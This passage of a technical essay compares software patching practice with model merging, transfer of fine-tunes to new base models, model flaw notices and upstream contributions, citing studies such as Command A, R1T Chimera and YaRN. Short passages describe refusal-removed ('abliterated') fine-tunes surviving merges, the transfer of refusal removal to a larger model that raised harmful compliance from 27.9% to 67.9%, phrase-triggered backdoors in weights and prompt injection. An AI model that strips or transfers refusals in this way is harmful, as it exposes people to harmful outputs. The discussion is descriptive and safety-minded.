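In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of eight base models separately for eight language tasks, merged the eight fine-tunes of each base model, and measured how much of the fine-tunes' accuracy the merged models kept. With plain averaging, the merged models lost between 13.7% and 29.0% of that accuracy on average. DARE was usually the worst of the five merging methods they tried, with losses of up to 66.1%.

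The losses varied greatly between tasks. In the averaged Qwen2.5 7B model, accuracy at judging whether a film review was favourable fell only from 96.0% to 94.5%. Accuracy at judging whether two questions meant the same thing fell from 88.0% to 63.2%, roughly what a model would score by always answering "no".

Cao and colleagues then did the same with public adapters for Mistral 7B, in 25 random groups of eight. In two-thirds of the groups, performance on at least one task fell by more than 30%. Only one group stayed within 10% of the original models. The combination of tasks affected the outcome far more than the merging method did.

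The study also tested whether the failures could be predicted. Measures of conflict between weights, such as how often two task vectors have opposite signs, hardly predicted which merges would fail. Running the fine-tuned models on the same input and comparing their internal representations, the lists of numbers each model computes from that input, was more informative. This undercuts the reasoning behind TIES, which looks for conflicts in the signs of the changes. It also means that a tool that flagged every conflicting weight, as Git flags conflicting lines, would be a poor guide to whether a merge will work.

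Cao and colleagues explain the failures geometrically. If two fine-tunes represent an input at points a distance Δ apart, a merged model can at best place it halfway between them, with a squared error of Δ²/4 for each. With more tasks and representations of d numbers, the unavoidable squared error can reach

Δ² · d / (2(d + 1)),

which approaches Δ²/2 when d is large. No clever choice of averaging weights can get around this if the fine-tunes really do represent the input so differently. The argument rests on an assumption about how merged models behave between their parents, so it supports the experiments more than it proves them.

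*Will it Merge?* (2026) found that public adapters lost less performance in a merge when the base model was already good at their task. Merging therefore tends to lose the contributions that add the most, which is a drawback for collective improvement.

Larger models may not solve the problem. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* cites evidence that gains from merging do not automatically grow with model size. Some newer methods avoid full merging. Qiu and colleagues, for example, merge the parts of the fine-tunes that combine well, store the others separately, and train a small router to choose among them for each input. This keeps more of each fine-tune's specialized skill, but it takes more storage, and someone has to train the router and test which parts to merge.

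### A developer that plans for merging

Merging works much better inside a company that designs its fine-tunes to be merged. *Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere, a Canadian developer, used merging to build a model with 111 billion weights. Cohere first trained a general instruction-following model, then made six specialists from it, for code, mathematics, safety, multiple languages, long documents, and answering from retrieved documents. It merged these, trained six new specialists from the merged model using reinforcement learning (training on a score for each answer) and related methods, and merged those too.

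Both merges were weighted averages, with weights that staff found by trial and error. Cohere also tried more elaborate methods but found no significant improvement. The merged model scored 1.8% below the specialists on average. Most measures stayed within 2.5% of the best specialist, and code performance dropped the most.

Different teams could work on different skills at the same time, each with its own data and methods, much as maintainers of different parts of the Linux kernel do. But Cohere could do several things that a stranger merging public models cannot:

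- It started every specialist from the same instruction-following model. Otherwise some specialists would have lacked training on features that others used, such as the markers for calling a tool.
- It looked for "collisions" by leaving out one specialist at a time and checking whether the others' scores rose. To prevent collisions, it mixed a little material from the other fields into each specialist's training. Even small differences in formatting between the specialists' shared data could cause a collision.
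- It tested candidate merges on about 500 measures. Computing a merge was cheap, and testing it was the bottleneck.
- It trained the merged model further. A few gentle steps brought many scores up to or above the specialists' own.

A final "polishing" stage then improved the model's style and repaired damage from merging. Human judges preferred the model to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 30.0% of coding comparisons before polishing and 46.8% afterwards. Cohere concluded that consistency between the specialist models mattered more than how good each one was. Maintainers of an open-source project can require such consistency from contributors, but people who merge strangers' fine-tunes have no way to require it.

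### DeepSeek Chimera

Outsiders have also produced a successful merge of very large models. In April 2025 TNG Technology Consulting, a German firm, released R1T Chimera, a merge of DeepSeek's R1 and V3-0324. R1 was strong at reasoning but wrote at great length before answering, while V3-0324 answered more briefly. DeepSeek had made both from the same base model, V3, which has 671 billion weights.

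V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In most of its layers, a router picks eight of 256 small sub-networks, or "experts", for each token (a word or part of one). In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) combined the experts from R1 with everything else, including the routers, from V3-0324. The resulting model scored about as well as R1 with roughly 40% fewer output tokens. TNG Technology Consulting's *New research paper on the "Assembly of Experts" for TNG's Chimera model* (2025) reports that the merge took less than an hour of processor time, and by June 2025 one hosting service was processing more than three billion tokens a day with the model.

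Klagges and colleagues also blended the two parents in many other proportions and were surprised that every blend worked. They take this as evidence that DeepSeek's models lie in the same valley. Their main tests were a set of conversation questions and a mathematics competition, so they could have missed faults elsewhere.

In July the firm released R1T2, which added a third parent, DeepSeek's updated reasoning model R1-0528. TNG Technology Consulting's *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025) describes it as more capable than R1 and more than twice as fast as R1-0528, though not quite as capable as R1-0528. VentureBeat reported that R1T2 achieved at least 90% of R1-0528's test scores with less than 40% of its output. R1T2 gave users a better balance of speed and ability than DeepSeek had offered.

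| | Public fine-tunes | Command A | R1T Chimera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of the parent models | Mostly unconnected people | Teams in one company | One developer |
| Models in each merge | 2 to 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Could the merger retrain clashing parents? | No | Yes | No |
| Training after the merge | None | Yes | None |
| Result | About 1 point above the base model, with all twelve | 1.8% below the specialists, before further training | About R1's scores with 40% fewer tokens |

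These results are not directly comparable. Hitit and colleagues tested whether a merge beat the base model in general, while Cohere measured how much of each specialist's skill remained. Model size may also explain part of the difference, since Cohere found merging very stable at 111 billion weights and Hitit and colleagues studied models with 3 to 8 billion.

Even so, coordination is probably the larger factor. Hitit and colleagues ran a second experiment with three mathematics and three medical fine-tunes of each Qwen3 model. Merging all six gave nearly the same results in each field as merging only that field's three, so even small models can combine separate fields with little loss of performance when the fine-tunes have clear roles. TNG didn't need to coordinate the development of Chimera's parent models because DeepSeek had already done so by making both from one model. Chimera therefore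 shows that outsiders can usefully recombine one developer's work, but it is much weaker evidence that they can pool their own.

### Inherited test scores

A merge can also pass on false improvements, such as a high score that a fine-tuned model got by training on the test questions (benchmark contamination). The person who made the merge may never learn where the score came from, because the recipe lists only the parent models.

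Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, studied 2,934 models from Hugging Face and found that a model's ancestry helps to predict how it will do on particular test questions. They did not look for contamination, but test results can also reflect memorised answers, and there is no obvious reason why a merged model would inherit its parents' abilities without those answers.

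Searching for good merges makes the problem worse, because a search that keeps the highest scores will favour contaminated parents. It will also favour lucky scores, as does picking the best of many public fine-tunes. Suppose somebody tests 200 merges on 2,500 questions each, and every merge would get 70% right in the long run. A single score has a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 200 scores will be about 2.5 points too high on average, more than twice the gain that Hitit and colleagues got from merging twelve fine-tunes. Similar merges tend to get the same questions right, so the real inflation would be smaller. A careful maker would use one set of questions to choose a merge and report its score on another, preferably one written after the parents' release.

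A small weakness of the in-the-wild study is that one of its Qwen3 4B fine-tunes, judging by its name, was trained on MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions that was also among the sixteen tests. Its maker may well have used only the collection's practice questions, which is legitimate, but a model trained for one exam will score better on it than on medical questions in general.

### Inherited unsafe behaviour

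Merges can also inherit unsafe behaviour from a parent. Hitit and colleagues warn that combining models without knowing what data went into them may amplify undesirable behaviour, privacy risks or misinformation. In their experiments, each set of twelve fine-tunes contained at least one labelled "abliterated", meaning that its maker had removed most of its refusals. None of the sixteen tests measured refusals, so a merge could have become less safe while its score went up.

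Averaging reduced each such fine-tune's changes to a twelfth of their size, which may have left little of their effect. But a small share of a parent's weights does not always mean a small share of its behaviour. As Klagges and colleagues increased R1's share in their blends, reasoning improved gradually, but one of R1's habits appeared abruptly. Blends with more than about half R1 usually produced the marker that R1 places at the end of its reasoning, and those with less generally did not. An unsafe habit could appear just as abruptly, so a test of one blend is weak evidence about a slightly different one.

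One of the six models Cohere merged specialized in safety, yet Cohere found that the polishing stage after the merges did most to make the model respond safely and helpfully. Someone who merges public weights without training the result skips that stage. For guidance on risks and limitations, TNG Technology Consulting's model card, *DeepSeek R1T Chimera*, refers users to guidelines that Microsoft wrote for a different model based on DeepSeek's.

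If somebody finds a fault, a merge is easier to repair than most models. Its maker can rebuild it repeatedly, leaving out one parent each time, as Cohere did to find collisions, and see which parent's removal fixes the fault. Leaving out that parent is much like reverting a bad patch in Git. The maker needs the exact recipe and a copy of every other parent, and has to repeat any training that came after the merge.

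## Carrying changes to a new base model and passing fixes down

Software and models both keep changing after other people have built on them. Someone with a private change wants to keep it when a new version of the original comes out, and someone with an old copy wants the fixes made to the original since. Software developers have established ways to do both.

### The software routine

Electron is a framework for building desktop applications with web technology. Its developers build it on two large outside projects, the Chromium browser and Node.js, and change both. According to Electron's documentation, they keep their changes as patch files in a folder and apply them in a fixed order to each new copy of the upstream code. If upstream developers have edited the same lines, Electron's developers may have to resolve the conflict by hand. The documentation calls every patch "a maintenance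 burden", partly because an upstream change can break a patch without causing a conflict or a compilation error. Contributors must justify each patch they add and should get it accepted upstream whenever they can.

Fixes pass downstream when maintainers backport them to older releases, distributors such as Debian build updated packages, and users install them. Security flaws are also listed in the CVE system, a shared public catalogue that gives each flaw a number and records which products it affects. A company can use a program to check the components it uses against that catalogue. A project that lists a library as a dependency can then take the repaired version, but one that has copied the library's code into its own has to apply the patch itself.

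### What a new base model does to an old change

A fine-tuner's change is a set of numbers computed for one set of weights, and it may not fit a new base model. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen3 4B and its successor, Qwen3.5 4B. The new model has 32 layers instead of 36. Three-quarters of its attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, are a different kind, and its vocabulary has grown from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000. An adapter for the old model contains matrices for parts that the new one lacks, so it won't load.

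App developers have met this problem with the closed model built into Apple's operating systems. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* told them to train a separate adapter for each version of the model and warned of "steep requirements to train (and re-train for OS updates)". When a developer asked for the version 27 toolkit in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, the reply was that Apple had stopped supporting adapters. People who have downloaded open weights are better off because they can keep using the old base model for as long as they like, though they then miss any improvements in the new one.

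### Adding the old change to the new base

If the new base has the same shape as the old one, there is a shortcut. The fine-tuner takes the task vector of the old fine-tune and adds it to the new base:

θ_new fine-tune = θ_new base + (θ_old fine-tune − θ_old base)

Suppose fine-tuning raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.62, and the new base has 0.55 in that position. The shortcut adds the same 0.12 to the new base's weight, making it 0.67. This needs no data or training, but it assumes that fine-tuning the new base would have moved each weight by about the same amount. The two bases must have the same number of layers, and the layers must be the same size, so that each weight in one matches a weight in the other. As with merging, they also need a shared training history.

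Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried this with the 8-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3.0 and 3.1. They subtracted the weights of the Llama 3.0 base model from those of Llama 3.0 Instruct, Meta's instruction-following version, and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base model. The scores in the table are percentages.

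| Test | Llama 3.0 Instruct | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 base + old change | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 81.1 | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Competition maths | 28.8 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| School science | 82.4 | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 31.5 | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
| General knowledge | 64.9 | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |
| Following instructions | 76.6 | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |

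With the old change added, a base model that followed instructions poorly followed them better than Meta's own new version. On five of the six tests, however, the transferred model is within 1.3 points of Llama 3.0 Instruct (first column), which the owner of the old fine-tune already had. The transfer preserved the old work, but the upgrade brought almost no improvement apart from instruction-following, probably because the two base models are about equally good on these tests.

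Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on roughly 15,000 examples each of Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, and carried the changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On a general-knowledge test in Turkish, the new model's score rose from 27.7% to 43.2%, the same as the old fine-tune's. In Malagasy it rose from 27.6% to 32.3%, 1.5 points above the old fine-tune. The Malagasy model is still weak, since the questions have four possible answers and guessing would score about 25%. The change didn't help in Sinhala, where the score went from 33.0% to 32.3%.

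A second experiment shows how much the training history matters. Ai2 publishes intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo 2 7B model, and Lin and colleagues treated five of them as successive releases. Checkpoints 1 to 3 come from the main pretraining phase, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. Checkpoints 4 and 5 come from a short second phase on selected data, after 6,000 and 12,000 further steps. The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 maths examples, then added the resulting changes to the other checkpoints. These are the scores on grade-school maths, in per cent:

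| | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Plus the change from checkpoint 1 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Plus the change from checkpoint 2 | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| Plus the change from checkpoint 3 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Plus the change from checkpoint 4 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| Plus the change from checkpoint 5 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Fine-tuned directly | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

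The shortcut did better than fine-tuning when the change was transferred from checkpoint 4 to 5, but it ruined the model when the change came from checkpoint 1 or 2, even though all five checkpoints have the same shape and come from the same training run. Lin and colleagues conclude that the shortcut works best between models that are close together, and that stronger models make better use of a transferred change. The second conclusion is less certain, because the two strongest checkpoints are also by far the closest together.

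Further fine-tuning can make up for a poor transfer. Checkpoint 5 scored 19.6% with the fine-tuning change transferred from checkpoint 1, and 78.6% after another round of fine-tuning. Checkpoint 5 fine-tuned in the ordinary way scored 75.5%. Part of the 3.1-point advantage may come from extra training, because the transferred change already included one round of training on the same examples.

Other researchers have extended the idea. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) proposes using the same sum in place of post-training a new base, with no further training, and reports performance comparable to post-training. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) handles releases that developers trained separately. It lines up the units of the two models before adding the change.

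### Moving an adapter to an updated model

An adapter stores a change to the base model's weights, so its owner can try to reuse it by loading it on the new base. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) imitated a series of updates by training Llama 3.1 8B further on biomedical papers, then Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news. An adapter made for the original model did worse on every updated version than on the original, but still better than no adapter.

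The plain sum can also combine the changes in the wrong proportions. In another test by Xu and colleagues, sorting newsgroup posts by topic, the plain sum scored 35.6%. Multiplying the base model's own change by 0.6 and the adapter by 1.9 raised the score to 77.2%. The right proportions varied from task to task, so they search for them automatically and then train the adapter briefly. With this method, adapters were ready for use up to 8.9 times faster than with the alternatives they tested.

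Chen and colleagues studied adapters that learn one person's habits on a phone. They used the records of 19 people who had each tagged between 92 and 251 films, and trained an adapter for each person to predict which of 15 tags that person would choose. They then replaced the adapters' base model, Qwen3 4B, once with a later version of the same shape and once with Qwen3.5 4B.

| Method after the upgrade | Same-shape update | New generation |
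|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy before the upgrade) | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Load the old adapter | 51.6% | Not possible |
| Use a general film-tagging adapter | 44.5% | About 47% |
| Retrain on the saved films and tags | 58.3% | 61.2% |
| Imitate the old model on the saved films | 58.1% | 59.5% |

The old adapter loaded without an error on the updated base model, which had the same shape, but it did worse for 18 of the 19 people and got 23% of the previously correct answers wrong. Electron's developers also encounter such silent breakage, but they can read the code to find the cause.

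Chen and colleagues developed the last method in the table. Before the phone discards the old model, it uses that model to estimate how likely each tag is for every saved film. It then stores these estimates and trains a new adapter to reproduce them. Because this method doesn't copy weights, the old and new models can have entirely different shapes.

The old adapter's weights were not even a useful starting point. Retraining from them instead of from the general adapter lowered accuracy by 1.0 point, and imitation lost 5.1 points. This conflicts with the findings of Lin and colleagues and Xu and colleagues. One possible reason is that Qwen's update also changed how the model encodes word positions, which is a bigger change than further training alone.

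### Carrying a change between different shapes

Some newer methods try to transfer a change between models of different shapes without training. In *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) transfer the effect of fine-tuning on a model's internal calculations. They run the old base, the old fine-tune and the new base on the same sample inputs, and record how fine-tuning shifted the numbers each block of layers produces. Next they find the rotation that best matches the old base's numbers to the new base's, and apply it to the shift. Finally they solve for the change in the new base's weights that comes closest to producing the rotated shift.

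In tests of this method on Qwen2.5 models, moving instruction-following from a model with 0.5 billion weights to one with 1.5 billion raised the larger model's score from 25.4% to 43.5%. Two earlier methods that convert the weights themselves, from *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) and *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026), reached 32.6% and 32.2%.

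Mathematical ability barely transferred. Applying the change from a 1.5-billion-weight maths model raised the 3-billion-weight base's score from 73.9% to 75.1%, but the small maths model itself scored 76.3%, so keeping it would have given better results. The language tests also used only one model family, and Rinaldi and colleagues do not claim that the method works between any two model designs.

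*Cross-LoRA* (2025) claims to convert adapters between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models without any data. Such results warrant some caution. Chen and colleagues tried a different published conversion method on two generations of Microsoft's Phi models, and the converted adapter scored 8.9%, compared with 26.3% for the new model with no adapter. They had to rebuild the method from its equations, so their version may explain some of the failure. *Proxy OPD* (2026) avoids converting weights by using the difference between Qwen2.5 7B and a maths-trained counterpart as a signal for training Qwen3 8B, but this requires another round of training.

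### When to retrain

Retraining is usually the better choice for someone who still has the training data. In Chen and colleagues' tests, retraining beat imitation on the new generation of Qwen, and it was better for nine out of ten people when the task was writing headlines in their style. On one phone, retraining the film adapter for Qwen3.5 4B took 10 minutes and about 5% of the battery, while imitation took 38 minutes and 20%. Imitation is mainly for people who have deleted their labels, perhaps for privacy.

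Others never had the training data. *GRAFT* (2026), which reuses public adapters on a different base, notes that the makers of several of them never released it. Retraining can also be impractical when there are many adapters. Xu and colleagues estimate that a service with 2,000 adapters, each taking four hours to retrain on one Nvidia A100 processor, would need 8,000 processor-hours for every update of the base. In these cases the shortcut is worth trying first, because it takes almost no effort to test. The new base is also worth testing unmodified, because the change may no longer be needed, as happened with the Sinhala fine-tune.

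### Why flaws stay in derivatives

A fine-tune or quantized copy contains its base model's weights, slightly altered or rounded. If the base has learned something false, or certain prompts can make it ignore its instructions, its derivatives will probably have the same fault unless their makers happened to train it away. When the base model's developer releases a repaired version, the derivatives stay as they were, like library code pasted into another program.

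Adapters are a partial exception, because the program that loads one usually fetches the base model separately. If the developer replaces the base model's files under the same name, the adapter's users get the fix the next time they download the base model. The adapter may also no longer work properly after the update, as happened with the same-shape Qwen update.

The owner of a fine-tune could try adding the repair to it, which gives

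θ_fine-tune + (θ_repaired base − θ_old base).

Rearranging the terms gives θ_repaired base + (θ_fine-tune − θ_old base), which is the shortcut again. Passing a fix down and carrying a change up are the same sum, so they work under the same conditions. Lin and colleagues found some evidence that improvements can be moved to an older model this way. Adding the weight changes from Llama 3.1's post-training to the Llama 3.0 base produced a model that scored 44.7% on competition maths, compared with 28.8% for Llama 3.0 Instruct. But a fine-tuner who adds a repair has to test that the flaw is gone and that the fine-tune still works.

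The same methods can also transfer harmful changes. Rinaldi and colleagues took a small Qwen model whose refusals had been removed and transferred that change to a larger one. The share of harmful requests that the larger model did not refuse rose from 27.9% to 67.9%.

### Notices for models

Model users have no real equivalent of the CVE notice, and some security specialists think they mostly don't need one. Nvidia argues that a CVE number for an individual model is usually "the wrong scope", because the real vulnerabilities are in the software that loads and uses the weights. The CVE Board's minutes record a similar view from its AI working group, which was drafting guidance on when flaws in AI systems should get a CVE number.

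This makes sense for many attacks. If text on a web page can make a chatbot delete files, the application's developer has given the chatbot too much power and can fix that. It is less convincing for a fault in the weights, such as a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. An application can limit the damage, but every copy of the weights still has the fault, and people who have built on them would want to know.

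Dangerous files do get something like a notice. Some model files use Python's pickle format, which can run any code hidden in the file when a program loads it. The security company Protect AI scans Hugging Face for this and some other threats, including backdoors built into a model's structure, and publishes its findings. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced the 16,977 models that the company's database listed in January 2026. They found 3,757 of them in the code of at least one public project, along with 419 fine-tuned derivatives and more than 1,200 deployed applications. One flagged model, used to judge the tone of a text, had over 655,000 downloads and 24 fine-tunes, some of which inherited the unsafe file format.

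A flag does not prove that a file is malicious, and some of these projects may never load the model. But Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in the code that used flagged models, and none of the patterns they found included a check of where the model came from. A public warning evidently does little if no tool shows it to the people using the model. These scans look for dangerous code and suspicious structures, so they cannot detect weights that make a model state falsehoods or behave badly.

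Reports about a model's behaviour go mainly to its developer. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, although eight of the twelve coordinate to some extent with other organisations. Someone who finds a flaw that affects several developers' models must usually tell each developer separately. Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several organisations. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) supports disclosure centres with subscriptions by tag, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3". The makers of Llama derivatives could subscribe to the same tag, but users of a derivative that doesn't name its parent would not know which tag to follow.

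### Maintenance after release

Even a good system of notices would need people to act on them, and most people who publish a model seem to leave it alone afterwards. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) found that 71% of models had fewer than five recorded changes and that the median model had one author. The median time between changes was 27 minutes, which looks more like uploading in stages than maintenance. Some models had many changes, mostly because a program saved the weights automatically during training.

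When the weights do change, users may not notice. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) counted about 524,000 changes that could have had their own version number, but only 3,471 declared versions. Many of the changes were surely too small to need one. But when a file changes and its name stays the same, users cannot tell whether the maker fixed a fault, introduced one or just converted the format. Both studies predate most of the models now on Hugging Face, so the exact shares may have changed.

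Developers who use models in their software also rarely replace them. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) examined 323 open-source GitHub projects that use downloaded models. The projects changed their models in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next (about 14%), and changed their software libraries three times as often. They tended to add new models while keeping the old ones.

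Fixes can be slow to reach software too. Banyongrakkul and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which developers put off library updates because updating takes work and might break something. Many programs therefore run for a long time with flaws that somebody has already fixed. Their owners can install the fix when they choose, but the owner of an abandoned fine-tune may have no fix to install and, without the training data, may not be able to make a good one.

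### Does the cost push people upstream?

In software, maintaining a private patch takes repeated work, which is a strong reason to send it upstream if the maintainers are reasonably likely to accept it. Fine-tuners also have more work to do each time they move to a new base model, so one might expect them to press the model's developers to adopt their changes.

For many fine-tuners, moving to a new base model costs little. The Linux Foundation's survey implied that each private fork took about $3,000 of staff time per release. By comparison, training an adapter for four processor-hours would cost $8 at an illustrative price of $2 an hour, and a full day of testing at the survey's $50 an hour would add $400. Fine-tuners can also avoid the cost by staying on the old base model, since running an old version is less risky for a text classifier than for an operating system that needs security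 fixes.

The chance of acceptance is close to zero, because most open-weight developers have no procedure for accepting changes to the weights. Electron's developers, by contrast, could submit a patch to Chromium and get an answer, although Chromium rejected it and they still carry it, according to Electron's release log. Many fine-tunes would also be unsuitable for the official model because other users don't need changes such as one person's film tags.

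The incentive to contribute upstream is strongest for people whose change would be useful to many others and who must redo it at every release, such as those adapting models to Malagasy. They would benefit if the developer's next model handled Malagasy well from the start, much as Llama 3.1 handled Sinhala better than its predecessor did. Their 15,000 examples would help the developer more than their altered weights, because the examples can be used to train any model, while the weights fit only the old one.

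## What flows back to the model's developer

Companies that publish open weights can benefit from an outsider's examples even if the outsider's weights are no help to them. People also send these companies fixes for the files that accompany the weights, patches for the software that runs the models, new training methods, test results and many complaints.

### Repairs to the files around the weights

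A model's repository holds several small text files besides the weights. The tokenizer files set out how to divide text into tokens, including special tokens that serve as markers. The chat template turns a conversation into a single text, with markers where each turn begins and ends. Configuration files hold settings, such as which marker ends generation. People can read these files and compare versions line by line, so patches to them work much as they do in software.

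Errors in these files, or in the programs that read them, can make a good model look bad. Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024) lists eight faults the company found soon after Google released its Gemma models, several of them in the programs that ran Gemma. For example, Gemma multiplies the numbers that represent each token by the square root of 3,072 (55.4256). In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, this rounds to 55.5, so a program that doesn't round it does a slightly different calculation. Another program error was storing word positions in bfloat16, which cannot represent every whole number above 256, so neighbouring words in a long text could end up with the same position.

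Unsloth later offered two corrections to Google's own code for Gemma 2, according to its report at the time. Its best-documented repair was to Microsoft's Phi-4. According to Unsloth, the model's settings used the wrong marker for the end of an answer and the same marker for padding, the filler that makes short training examples as long as the others. Training programs ignore padding when they measure error, so fine-tuning Phi-4 with these settings risked teaching it never to stop. The chat template also opened a new assistant turn even when the program had not requested one.

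In *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, gugarosa of Microsoft turned the suggestions into a pull request, ran extra tests to check that the model had lost no ability, and merged it in early 2025. One user complained in *Request to fix bugs quicker next time* that this had taken almost a month, and that many people now had a faulty copy they would probably never update.

| Repair | Offered to | Outcome |
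|---|---|---|
| Gemma: store positions more precisely | Transformers, Hugging Face's model library | Accepted in version 4.38.2 |
| Gemma: use an approximate form of one function | Transformers | Pull request open in March 2024; later versions use the approximate form |
| Gemma 2: two corrections to number precision | Google's code for the model | Submitted as pull request 67 |
| Phi-4: end marker, padding and chat template | Microsoft's model repository | Merged after testing |

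In 2026 someone filed a request in Microsoft's Phi-4 repository to undo part of the repair. According to the request, Phi-4 often ends short answers with the old end marker. After "The capital of France is Paris.", the model gives the old marker a probability of 72% and the new one 27%. The settings now recognise only the new marker, so when the model produces the old one, it continues with unrelated text until it reaches its limit. The requester proposed listing both markers and keeping the rest of Unsloth's changes, a way of working familiar to kernel developers.

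Outsiders still need an insider to accept their fixes. In 2024, a Hugging Face employee, pcuenq, got a correction, *Fix tokenizer*, into Google's Gemma repository in about five days, but pcuenq also belonged to Google's organisation on Hugging Face. Unsloth was still finding faults two years later, and its *Gemma 4 Fine-tuning Guide* says the company fixed many bugs in Gemma 4 training that affected everyone, whichever tools they used.

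### The software that runs the models

Three widely used programs for running open models are ordinary open-source projects. llama.cpp runs quantized copies on personal computers, vLLM serves many users at once from a data centre, and researchers use Transformers to load and train models. In the *Transformers documentation*, Hugging Face asks contributors to fork the repository and send a pull request, and invites bug fixes, documentation and support for new models. In July 2026, dparkmit had Claude collect the full history of eighteen major open-source AI projects for *Your First Pull Request Used to Be a Coin Flip*, and found roughly 143,000 pull requests from engineers outside the project teams.

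Model developers gain directly from this work. When Alibaba released Qwen3-Next in September 2025, it had a new kind of attention layer that llama.cpp could not run. Piotr Wilkin, a contributor from outside Alibaba, wrote the missing support. The project merged it in late November, which let people run the model on their own computers with llama.cpp.

DeepSeek built its own serving software on outsiders' code. In April 2025 it explained that it had started from an early copy of vLLM and changed it so heavily over more than a year that it could no longer easily publish the result. It decided to separate out useful features and offer those to existing projects. The burden of maintaining a private fork led DeepSeek to contribute upstream, as it leads chipmakers to contribute to the Linux kernel.

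Collective improvement therefore works well in the code around open models. But a faster vLLM runs every developer's models faster, so a developer whose model inspired the work gains no advantage over its rivals.

### Longer context, from a forum post to DeepSeek

Methods also come back, and the best-known case began among hobbyists who wanted Llama to read longer texts. Llama keeps track of word order by rotating pairs of numbers. At position m, pair i turns through the angle m·θᵢ, where

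θᵢ = b^(−2i/d).

Here b is a base, originally 10,000, and d is how many numbers are rotated, 128 in Llama. The fastest pair makes a full turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. The first Llama was trained on stretches of 2,048 tokens, during which the slowest pair turns only about 14 degrees. On longer texts, the slow pairs reach angles that were absent from training, and the model's output degrades badly.

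In June 2023 a hobbyist called kaiokendev tried dividing every position by a constant so that a model could handle longer text. To fit four times as much text, for example, the program treats position 8,000 as position 2,000. Researchers at Meta had found the same trick independently and published it within days, acknowledging kaiokendev's blog post. The trick needs some fine-tuning to work well because it also slows the fast-rotating pairs, which the model uses to tell neighbouring words apart.

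Days later a user called bloc97 posted a different formula on LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum. This one leaves the positions alone and raises the base. For a context s times as long,

b′ = b · s^(d/(d−2)).

The fastest pair then turns as before, the slowest turns s times more slowly, and the others fall in between. For s = 4, the base rises from 10,000 to about 40,900. People could change this one number in a model they had already downloaded and use the model on longer texts without training.

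Bloc97, whose real name is Bowen Peng, then worked with Jeffrey Quesnelle, Honglu Fan and Enrico Shippole on a refined version called YaRN, which they published in August 2023. YaRN leaves pairs that make more than 32 full turns within the original context unchanged, slows those that make less than one turn by the factor s, and slows the rest by an amount in between. It also slightly sharpens the model's attention. With a short round of fine-tuning, the four extended Llama 2's context to 128,000 tokens.

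DeepSeek used YaRN in 2024 to extend the context window of its V3 model from 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then 128,000, with only 1,000 training steps for each stage. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, used it for Kimi K2, and OpenAI used it for its open-weight gpt-oss models. What Meta gained is less clear, although the hobbyists had been working on Meta's weights. Meta raised the base to 1,000,000 for Code Llama, the same kind of change as in the forum post, and its code for Llama 3.1 sorts the pairs into three bands much as YaRN does. Meta may have arrived at either method on its own.

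Other developers could adopt YaRN because it is a few lines of arithmetic. Any developer can read it, try it on a small model and apply it to weights its inventors have never seen, none of which they can do with a fine-tune.

### An optimizer from a speed contest

The second route started from open training code rather than an open-weight model. In 2024 Keller Jordan began a public contest to train a small language model, with 124 million weights, to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight Nvidia processors. The starting point was Andrej Karpathy's open code, which took 45 minutes to reach that level. Contestants publish the code and logs for each record, so the next person can build on them.

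In October 2024 Jordan cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9 with Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights). For a matrix of weights, a few directions usually dominate those changes and the model learns slowly in all the others. Muon keeps a running average M of recent gradients, separates it into directions and their strengths, M = UΣVᵀ, and sets every strength to 1:

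W ← W − η UVᵀ.

Separating the matrix exactly would take too long, so Muon gets close to UVᵀ with five rounds of matrix multiplication.

Many tricks that help a tiny model do nothing for a large one. Moonshot tested Muon on bigger models and published the results in February 2025. It found that some weights grew too large during long runs, and that the right size of step depended on the shape of the matrix. For a matrix with r rows and c columns, its corrected rule is

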